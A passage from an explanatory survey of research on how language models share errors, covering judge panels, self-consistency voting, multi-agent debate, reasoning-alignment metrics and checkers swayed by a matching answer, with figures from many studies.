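The comparison makes the best model in the group look better than it should, because the researchers picked it afterwards using the same answer key. Someone without the key would not know which model to pick, and a vote at least protects against picking a bad one.

### Newer models and different developers

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses is better. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from a safety data set, the correlation was 0.60, and their combined vote was right 68.0% of the time, below the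 judges' individual average of 71%.

A panel can have a high effective number of votes and still be inaccurate. Ten judges built from five small open models had 3.75 effective votes on the same RewardBench pairs, but their majority was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three newer models.

Errors in the answer key matter more when models are this accurate. If 2% of the labels were wrong and all three judges answered those questions correctly, each judge would be marked wrong on the same 2% of questions, which is a quarter of its recorded 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random barely changed the correlation, but they report this for the small open models, which make many more errors of their own.

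The overlap is larger still in *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark in which models classify passages from financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong, and 27 of these were the same passages. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share two or three. The figures imply an error correlation of about 0.75, although some of the passages may be ambiguous. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test.

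Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out what such correlations mean for very large panels. They collected 174,384 yes-or-no votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as reviewing code and checking solutions to mathematical problems. In their statistical model, each vote depends on a hidden score with one part common to all members and one part of the member's own. Voting averages out the individual parts but leaves the common part untouched. If each member is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, an unlimited panel still errs with probability

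Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The hidden correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6. (Correlations between hidden scores run higher than correlations between recorded errors, so this is not directly comparable with Kohli's 0.391.) With p = 0.8, the formula gives an error rate of about 14%. Adding voters forever would remove less than a third of a single model's 20%.

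Mixing models from different companies brought little benefit in these studies. The two OpenAI models in Kohli's study had an error correlation of 0.437, only slightly above the average of 0.389 for models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for capability and task. In the Colombian law test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

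How models write may predict their shared mistakes better than who made them does. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how similar two models' texts were by how much the texts shrank when compressed together, since texts with more patterns in common compress better. On ten separate benchmarks, the excess of shared wrong answers over chance averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for those with the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance on average.

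### Hard questions or shared causes

Models may get the same questions wrong because they learned the same falsehoods, or because some questions are hard for any model. Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs that differences in difficulty alone are enough to make errors correlate. Researchers have reached almost opposite conclusions about how much of the correlation between models' errors this explains.

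Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed about a sentence pair. The panel was 72.0% accurate, 22 points below what independent judges would achieve. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of that gap to difficulty when pairs are divided into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% when they are divided into ten. In a second test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement, which removes every source of correlation except difficulty. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

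*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) estimated difficulty from the models' own answers instead. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498. Zinner fitted an item response model, which is used in educational testing to estimate each test-taker's ability, each question's difficulty and how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. After Zinner subtracted its predictions, the median correlation between the AI models was −0.018. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained. Zinner concludes that shared difficulty could account for most of the joint failures.

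Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined this kind of adjustment more closely in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Garg also co-wrote the study of coincidence rates. On the Helm and HuggingFace data, accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations that earlier methods had found and made some slightly negative. They then fitted the same item response model to OpenAI's models alone, which probably share data and design. The correlations among those models fell to the level of noise, then returned as the researchers added other companies' models to the fit.

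Suppose ten models learned from web pages that misdate a treaty, and all ten give the wrong year. The item response model estimates difficulty from the models' own failures, so it rates the question as extremely difficult and predicts all ten failures. It therefore attributes the errors to difficulty rather than to the shared source, even though anyone with a reliable history book would find the question easy.

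The method almost guarantees an average close to zero. In a standard fit of the kind of statistical model Zinner used, the software sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of right answers equals the actual number. The differences between actual and predicted results then add up to zero on every question, so if one model does better than predicted, at least one other must do worse. The average covariance between models therefore comes out slightly below zero, whatever caused their mistakes. The adjustment can still show that some pairs are more alike than the rest, but not that all the models share a flaw.

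Jo and colleagues prove a more general result, that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared failure. An analyst could treat every possible pattern of right and wrong answers across the models as a separate type of question. Within each type, every model's result is fixed, so no correlation remains. Analysts must therefore decide in advance which kinds of difficulty can explain shared failures without counting as evidence that the models are dependent. For Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence. For HuggingFace, they concluded that some shared behaviour was real, because the models fell into groups that matched their origins better than their strengths in particular subjects.

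Measuring difficulty independently of the models being compared avoids this problem but can miss what makes a question hard for them. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the leading models' errors for difficulty as measured by the small open models, and the average correlation on RewardBench rose only from 0.465 to 0.467. But the small models' errors hardly predicted which questions the leading models would get wrong (the correlation was only 0.07), so adjusting for them could not have changed much.

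For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide, and still found an average excess of about 0.14. This method corrects for tempting wrong options but not fully for question difficulty, because it uses each model's overall error rate rather than its chance of getting that particular question wrong.

The two explanations also overlap. Some of the hardest Colombian questions depended on court rulings from after the models' training data ended, so they were hard for all 15 models because of a limitation the models share. Others referred to a document that the models had not received, so any test-taker would have failed them. An item response model would classify both kinds simply as difficult.

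### Why the cause matters little to a voter

Someone relying on a vote needs to know how often a shared answer is wrong, and usually does not know which questions are hard. In the earlier example, the two programs' failures were independent on each input, yet when the programs gave the same yes-or-no answer, it was wrong 15% of the time. Adjusting for difficulty would reduce the correlation between their failures to zero but would not correct any of their answers.

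*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the same effect in Fermi estimation, the rough numerical estimation of unfamiliar quantities. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the deviations from its own average were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But the average errors of different models on each question had a correlation of 0.827, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging across 15 models would shrink independent biases by a factor of 3.87, but in the main comparison it did not shrink the actual biases at all (a factor of 1.00).

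The votes are not independent even when a question is easy for people. On the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of Kohli's annotators agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

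## Agreement among repeated samples from one model

Models from different companies often share mistakes. Repeated samples from a single model have even more in common, because they come from the same weights and usually the same prompt. The self-consistency method nevertheless uses agreement among them as a sign of correctness, and it has raised accuracy considerably on some tasks.

### How self-consistency works

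Wang and colleagues put a few solved examples (eight for arithmetic) before the question so that the model writes out its steps as the examples do. A short program then extracts the final answer from each sample, usually the number after the words "The answer is", and counts how many samples gave each answer.

Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems, when it wrote one output and always took the most probable word. It solved 74.4% when the most common answer among 40 samples was used instead. The same change raised an early GPT-3 model's score from 14.6% to 23.4%. Voting in this way can help even a model that is usually wrong, because the right answer only has to be more common than any other. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of samples and no single wrong answer in more than 5%, the most common answer in a large set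 of samples will almost certainly be right.

If 40% of samples give the same wrong number and no other answer is as common, a large vote will almost certainly be wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, describe how the vote converges on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, as the number of samples grows. The chance that at least one sample is right also keeps rising, so a model can produce the right answer many times without the vote selecting it. Self-consistency therefore depends on wrong answers being scattered.

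### Measuring how far wrong answers scatter

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples for one question are the same. If there are n wrong answers, and n_a of them give the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers.

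Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is wrong six times. Four of the wrong answers are identical, and the other two match nothing else. The index is the share of pairs of wrong answers that match, which here is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. The repeated wrong answer beats the right one by four votes to two. If all six wrong answers had been different, the index would be 0 and the right answer would have won with two votes. The index is the one-model counterpart of the wrong-answer coincidence rate.

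Althoubi studied the effect of long written reasoning on a model's mistakes. The study used Qwen3, a family of openly released models whose long reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion weights, in both modes, and added four other models for comparison. Counting each Qwen3 mode separately, this made eight setups. Each answered 1,171 problems eight times, which produced 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

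The table gives the collision index and the share of problems on which fewer than half of a model's answers were right. Each cell shows the figure with reasoning off, then on.

| Problem set | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
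| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. This may be because reasoning removes the easy mistakes and leaves only questions with a tempting wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi kept only the problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One comparison then had too few problems to use. In the other nine, the index still rose, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before the restriction.

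The individual differences are uncertain, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero. The evidence is that all ten differences point the same way, but they come from only two sets of weights, so they are not ten independent confirmations. With reasoning off, the models still wrote about 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 6,300 with reasoning on, so the experiment compares short written reasoning with long.

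### Why the net cost is small

A majority of right answers always wins the vote, so the distribution of wrong answers matters only when right answers are in the minority. Averaged over the ten comparisons, reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6%. With reasoning, the model's mistakes are harder to outvote when it fails, but it fails much less often.

These effects roughly cancel out in how much voting helps. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four others. But the reasoning models had fewer errors to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups. On the other four problem sets, voting removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the others'. Althoubi also found that when only a minority of samples were right, voting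 still produced the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is in the expected direction but too uncertain to count as confirmation.

The usual measure of how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the smaller Qwen3 on MATH-500, this probability was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on, and the larger Qwen3 showed a similar drop. Answers are more likely to be right with reasoning on, but agreement among the samples is slightly worse at separating the right ones from the wrong ones. The drop did not appear when Althoubi compared the averages of all the reasoning and non-reasoning models, so it may be specific to Qwen3.

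### Weighting votes by confidence

In two studies, giving more weight to samples in which the model was more confident did little or nothing to improve on a plain vote. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting on eight models and five problem sets, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result 98.5% of the time, and when they differed the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. In 2022, Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by the probability of each output, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote.

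In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) recorded the probability that Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, gave to each option on four-option questions at the moment it wrote its answer. In the median sample that disagreed with the most common answer, the odds for the chosen option over the next most likely were still at least 780 million to one. This is probably because the text the model had already written committed it to an answer, so it was just as certain in samples that disagreed. The model's confidence helped slightly to distinguish questions it got right from those it got wrong, but it did not show which sample to believe on a single question.

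In a more favourable result, *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) reports that a confidence-weighted vote worked better than choosing a single response by the spread of its activations. This is evidence for voting over picking one response, but it does not show whether the weights improve on a plain vote.

### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats in every sample. For each question, they took the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable word, then sampled 15 more. They call an error self-consistent if all 16 answers are wrong and mean the same thing. In tests of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent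 errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Methods that rely on disagreement between samples cannot detect self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning and measures their spread across the groups. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent errors. The second figure can fall below chance (0.5) because samples sometimes vary when the answer is right, but self-consistent errors show no spread.

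A classifier trained on the model's own activations reached 0.79 on the self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations as it read the answer raised this to 0.87. Few of these errors carried over between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This overlap is much smaller than the coincidence rates on multiple-choice leaderboards, but the test is stricter because the second model must repeat the mistake in every sample. Llama was also a much larger model than Qwen.

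Newer models make consistent mistakes too. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from financial exams and reports, and on reworded versions with the same meaning. According to Bahuguna's summary, the models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same answer to every version. Of those errors, 77.7% were identical in every version.

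Given these figures, a consistency score of at least 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Even if every right answer had scored that high, the odds of being right would rise only from 9 to 1 to 15 to 1, and one in 16 high-scoring answers would still be wrong. In the earlier example of two correlated models, the second model's agreement had a likelihood ratio of 2.9.

### Voting on hard questions

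Agreement is worth even less on questions that are difficult for a model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, with 50 samples per question from GPQA Diamond and AIME. The majority answer was more likely to be right when more samples agreed, but the rank correlation was only between 0.20 and 0.59, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

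GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, had the highest agreement on GPQA Diamond. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% overall, so strong agreement barely changed the odds that an answer was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.2). Agreement was more informative for GPT-4.1 mini when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, with a ratio of about 1.9. The participants did not record exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions and again found that GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than GPT-4.1 mini did but was no more accurate.

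Agreement was still useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation, Ding stopped once a consensus had formed, which used 60% fewer samples on average without increasing the error rate. Further samples would mostly have repeated the same answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote among 64 samples on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. But overall accuracy rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

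Voting can do worse than a single sample on most questions and still raise average accuracy, because it pushes the chance of a right answer on each question towards 0 or 1. Suppose that on two of three questions, 20% of samples are right and 50% give the same wrong option. On the third, 40% are right and each wrong option gets 20%. Choosing the most common answer from many samples gets the first two questions wrong and the third right. This is worse than a single sample on the first two, but average accuracy rises from 26.7% to 33.3%.

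High agreement can be a poor guide to which answers to trust. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for random guessing. Bahuguna calls the weak link between agreement and correctness unexplained. Althoubi proposes that reasoning concentrates the errors, but that can't be the whole explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. Both were also small and old, and Llama's accuracy was close to chance even before majority voting.

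### When the prompt misleads every sample

Samples can also agree because of something in the prompt. Ding tested this by changing the order of the options on 48 GPQA Diamond questions. GPT-4.1 mini's majority picked the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, compared with 25% for an even spread. The mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reordered, though the confidence intervals overlap because there were so few questions. When all samples see the options in the same order, a preference for certain positions looks like agreement about the content. Using a different order for each sample would expose some of that false agreement.

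Irrelevant text can also mislead every sample. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Each model answered every version five times, always choosing the most probable next word. Such runs can still differ slightly, and Akimitsu measured their stability by how often the final answer changed.

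The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, but the average stability score was 0.87 with or without it. Checking whether a model repeated its answer would therefore not have revealed the extra mistakes.

The average includes small changes in opposite directions. With the red herring, stability fell by 0.015 for models that reason by default and rose by about 0.017 for the five models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu concludes that the models without reasoning settle on a wrong answer, while the reasoning models' answers vary more. This does not necessarily contradict Althoubi's finding, because the stability score covers right and wrong answers together and the comparison is between different models, whereas Althoubi looked only at wrong answers and kept the weights fixed.

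### Repeated readings of one unfinished argument

Some systems try to save computation by looking for agreement within a single chain of reasoning. They interrupt the model at intervals, ask for its current answer, and stop when several answers in a row are the same. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this on three sets of mathematics problems with two small reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B. An early consensus formed in 679 of 684 chains, half the time within the first tenth of the text. The answer at that point was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the models finished their reasoning. In one case, the model gave 37 as its answer ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46.

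Many of these early answers seem to be placeholders, produced because the software required an answer. In the first tenth of a chain, rewording the request for an answer changed the answer 54% of the time. Annotators examined 134 wrong answers from a separate test and judged that the model had settled on the answer in only about a quarter of cases. Requiring a longer run of identical answers helped, but eliminated most of the savings. Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement, and none met any of the three combinations of accuracy and savings they had set in advance.

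Agreement among these readings is much weaker than agreement among self-consistency samples. Each reading includes all the text behind the previous one, so an early mistake can affect every reading. In self-consistency, each sample starts again from the question, so a mistake in one doesn't carry over to the next.

### What varied samples show about independence

On any one question, samples that each start from scratch behave like independent draws from the same model. In the Fermi estimates in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, groups of 30 samples had almost exactly the error expected from independent draws.

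The groups were still hardly more accurate than a single sample. In the median model, the average error that all samples shared on each question accounted for about 91% of the variation in error across questions, so 30 samples were worth about 1.1 independent estimates. Combining them reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas it would have reduced it by 74% to 79% if each model's estimates had been scattered evenly around the right answer to each question.

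When samples with different written reasoning reach the same answer, the answer probably doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky choice of words. Random arithmetic slips are also unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in 40 separate calculations. But a factual error the model learned in training can affect all 40. Suppose a model has learned the wrong density for a metal and has to find the mass of a block of it. One sample might multiply the density by the volume, another might compare the block with the same volume of water, and a third might work in different units. If all three calculate correctly from the wrong density, they will get the same wrong mass.

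If a model has learned the wrong value for a density, more samples would only show more precisely how often it gives the resulting answer. Rewording the question could reveal a misleading prompt, but it wouldn't change the value the model learned. To find the mistake, someone would have to look up the density or ask a model that had learned the right one.

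## One answer, different written arguments

The three calculations are written differently, but they share the premise that matters, the wrong density. Two arguments can also use almost the same words and contradict each other. A method for comparing the arguments behind a shared answer therefore has to compare their substance and ignore their phrasing.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate the problem with a schematic case of a patient whose heart beats too slowly. Three AI agents all choose atropine, the right drug, but give incompatible mechanisms. The first, which is correct, is that atropine blocks the M2 muscarinic receptors through which the vagus nerve slows the heart. The second is that it activates β1-adrenergic receptors, as adrenaline does. The third is that it inhibits acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down the chemical that slows the heart,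 which would slow the heart further. Atropine wins a vote unanimously, but an AI that relied on the third mechanism could withhold it from a patient poisoned by a nerve agent. Nerve agents kill by inhibiting that same enzyme, and atropine is a standard antidote.

### Comparing arguments step by step

Wang and Yang's metric, CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment), covers only the agents that gave the majority answer, and only questions where at least two did. Software splits each agent's text into steps, using numbered or bulleted points if there are any and sentences if not. It then compares every step of one argument with every step of the other in two ways. An embedding model turns each step into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the steps are, with 1 as the maximum. A separate model estimates the probability that the two steps contradict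 each other. For a step r in one argument and a step s in the other,

align(r, s) = −1 if the probability of contradiction is above 0.7, and cos(r, s) otherwise.

CARA scores each step by its highest alignment with any step of the other argument. It averages these scores in both directions and over all pairs of agents, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Wang and Yang also report the similarity on its own and a contradiction rate, the share of best-matched steps that contradict each other.

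Scoring each step only by its best match makes a contradiction easy to miss. Suppose two agents each write two steps about the atropine patient. In one step, both say that the slow heartbeat needs treatment, and these two versions have a similarity of 0.95. In the other, one agent gives the mechanism as M2 blockade and the other as β1 activation, so this pair scores −1. But each mechanism step can also match the other agent's heartbeat step, with a similarity of perhaps 0.6, and this higher score replaces the −1. The arguments then score (0.95 + 0.6)/2 = 0.775, or 0.89 after rescaling, which is an ordinary score in the study. If the contradiction had counted, the rescaled score would have been 0.49.

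The published averages suggest that this happens often. On one set of questions, before any debate, the average similarity was 0.801 and the contradiction rate was 10.4%. If a tenth of the steps had scored −1, the combined score before rescaling would have been about 0.61, but it was 0.79. The combined score therefore measures little more than similarity, and the contradiction rate provides separate information.

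### Debate with and without named grounds

Wang and Yang ran three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, on two sets of medical questions. The 500 MedQA questions follow the style of the US medical licensing exam and have four options each. The 499 MedThink-Bench questions have up to ten options and come with reasoning steps written by experts. In ordinary debate, which follows the design of Du and colleagues, each copy answered alone, read the other two responses and answered again.

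In a version that Wang and Yang call the Grounded Debate Protocol, agents had to make one claim per step and name the medical fact, mechanism or guideline supporting it. In the second round, they also had to agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by the other agents. In the prompt, Wang and Yang told them not to change their answers merely because the others disagreed.

| Stage | Similarity, MedQA | Contradictions, MedQA | Similarity, MedThink-Bench | Contradictions, MedThink-Bench |
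|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before debate | 0.801 | 10.4% | 0.801 | 14.4% |
| Ordinary, after debate | 0.787 | 3.5% | 0.769 | 5.4% |
| Grounded, before debate | 0.835 | 11.7% | 0.836 | 13.7% |
| Grounded, after debate | 0.912 | 9.8% | 0.914 | 12.7% |

After ordinary debate, agents that shared an answer contradicted each other much less, but their arguments were also less alike. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. They think agents drop the statements they disagree about without replacing them with shared ones, or adopt each other's answers without the reasons. Debaters' combined score was lower than that of agents that only voted, by a negligible 0.08 standard deviations on MedQA and by 0.30 on MedThink-Bench. The gap was 1.32 in a repeat with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink-Bench questions.

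The fall in contradictions is less certain, because CARA excludes questions on which no two agents agree. Before ordinary debate, it excluded 0.4% of MedQA questions and 5.6% of MedThink-Bench questions. After debate, it excluded 15.2% and 14.2%, and these were probably harder questions, where contradictions would be more common. If agents had contradicted each other on the excluded questions as often as independent voters normally do, the rates after debate would still have been low, at 4.6% and 6.9%. In the worst case, with a contradiction at every step, the rates would have been 18.2% and 18.8%, higher than for independent voters. That case is far more extreme than anything Wang and Yang observed, and even then the combined score would have dropped.

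Shorter answers could explain part of both changes. Just before their first answer, the agents were told to think step by step, but just before their second, they were told only to use the other responses and give an answer in a fixed format. Some then wrote no reasoning. On 100 MedThink-Bench questions, 5% of the agents that gave the majority answer had no steps to compare. An agent that writes less makes fewer claims that can be contradicted and covers less of what the others wrote. Ordinary debate also reduced the share of the experts' reasoning steps that appeared in the agents' arguments, from 87.4% to 80.2%.

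Grounded debate raised the combined score by 1.43 to 1.99 standard deviations compared with ordinary debate. Most of this gain remained after Wang and Yang deleted the labels that the protocol adds to each step. But agents that have to discuss one another's claims will share vocabulary even if their reasoning hasn't converged. Contradictions barely fell, and among the 50 right answers with the lowest scores on MedQA, arguments with contradictory premises rose from 2 after ordinary debate to 12 after grounded debate. Wang and Yang attribute this to agents naming their grounds, which exposes contradictions that vague text would hide. In one case, about a man in shock from blood loss, two of the three agents wrote that the resistance of his blood vessels falls, when it actually rises to keep blood flowing to his organs. Both agents then corrected themselves and chose the right treatment.

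Accuracy did not improve when the agents' arguments became more similar. It was 81.4% on MedQA and 39.1% on MedThink-Bench after grounded debate, compared with 83.8% and 41.5% for independent votes. Those differences are not statistically significant, but there is no evidence here that making agents reason alike makes them more reliable.

It is also unclear how well CARA measures what a person would call the same reasoning. Three medically trained annotators rated 50 pairs of arguments for shared answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They agreed closely with one another, but their average rating had a correlation of only 0.26 with CARA, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 50 pairs. Similarity alone did slightly better, at 0.31. Wang and Yang attribute the weak correlation to the narrow range of scores in the sample, and note that the average rating rose from 4.00 in the third of pairs with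 the lowest CARA scores to 4.71 in the third with the highest. But a 4 on this scale means the same core reasoning and key facts, so even the pairs with the lowest CARA scores mostly looked alike to the annotators.

### Wording, route and premise

Two arguments for the same answer may differ only in wording. They may also use different but sound methods, like the division and the digit test for 1,001, or rest on incompatible premises, as with atropine. These differences affect the usual measures as follows.

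| Difference between the arguments | Embedding similarity | Contradiction detector | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | High | No contradiction | High |
| Different sound routes | Lower | No contradiction | Low |
| Incompatible premises | Often high | Contradiction, if it compares the right steps | Low |

Embeddings capture topic better than truth. "Atropine blocks the receptor" and "atropine activates the receptor" concern the same things, so their embeddings are close. When Wang and Yang applied CARA to agents with different final answers, the scores were still between 0.83 and 0.95. GPT-4o, judging the same pairs, gave them 2 or 3 out of 5.

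Two-way entailment is the basis of the conditional stability score in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*. The distance between two claims c and d is

1 − ½ [P(c implies d) + P(d implies c)].

The score is small for a paraphrase and close to 1 for both a contradiction and a pair of unrelated claims, so it can't distinguish a different but sound argument from one with an incompatible premise. Separate scores for similarity and contradiction could distinguish all three cases.

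None of these measures tests whether an argument is sound, so an argument based on a false rule, such as the palindrome rule, can be mistaken for a second valid proof.

Wang and Yang's classification has this problem. They used rules based on the scores to sort the 50 lowest-scoring right answers on MedQA after ordinary debate, and put 23 under "complementary reasoning", meaning different paths that don't contradict each other. They rate this as severe, alongside agents that give no reasoning, and count its disappearance under grounded debate as a success. If some of those paths were sound, grounded debate may have removed independent support for the answer.

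A language model that reads both arguments can follow an instruction to ignore phrasing. In *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025), such a judge agreed with people on 41 of 50 pairs of solutions they had classed as different approaches. It also agreed on 37 of 50 pairs they had classed as the same approach, so it mistook the same approach for a new one in about a quarter of those pairs.

Judges can also look for a shared mistake. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generates arguments that a seventh-grade student might give for a particular wrong answer, and uses a judge to group them by misconception. The judge in *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) decides whether two solutions reached the same wrong answer through the same basic error, even if they express it differently. Such a judge might recognise that three calculations depend on one wrong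 density. But in both papers the researchers already know the answer is wrong, and someone relying on agreement does not.

### How often a right answer rests on a bad argument

Rules like model B's would matter little if bad arguments almost never led to right answers. Estimates of the share of right answers reached through bad arguments range from about 1% to more than 80%, partly because researchers count different things as bad arguments.

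Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, studied 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps. The researchers labelled each final answer as right or wrong and marked the first step containing a false claim. They counted a false statement as an error even if the model later corrected it, but they did not count abandoned approaches or missing proofs of plausible claims.

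Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained at least one error, but only two (1.3% of the 154) lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. Of the other 22, eight had errors in an abandoned approach or in something the model corrected before its conclusion, seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation slips that did not change the answer.

Both of those questions were easy to get right by luck. Part of one was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down in a violin with a mute on its bridge. The model argued instead that an amplitude goes down, but the frequency happens to go down as well. The other question was how many values in a theoretical physics problem lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of them were identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Since both are below 14, its count was still right.

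The labels involve judgment. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions and AI models annotated all of them. The two sets of labels agreed 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled the label in 16 of the 24 cases. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers were available during labelling, which may have made it easier to miss subtle errors in solutions with right answers.

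Their main experiment shows how strongly a matching answer can influence a checker. Eight models looked for errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the correct answer raised the share of faulty solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the solution's own answer was wrong, but gave no clear improvement when it was right. The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was the correct one. The share of these solutions the models flagged was 66 points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. If checkers treat agreement among models the same way, a shared answer could make them overlook errors in the arguments for it. Someone who uses a model to check arguments could avoid this by not telling it what the other models answered.

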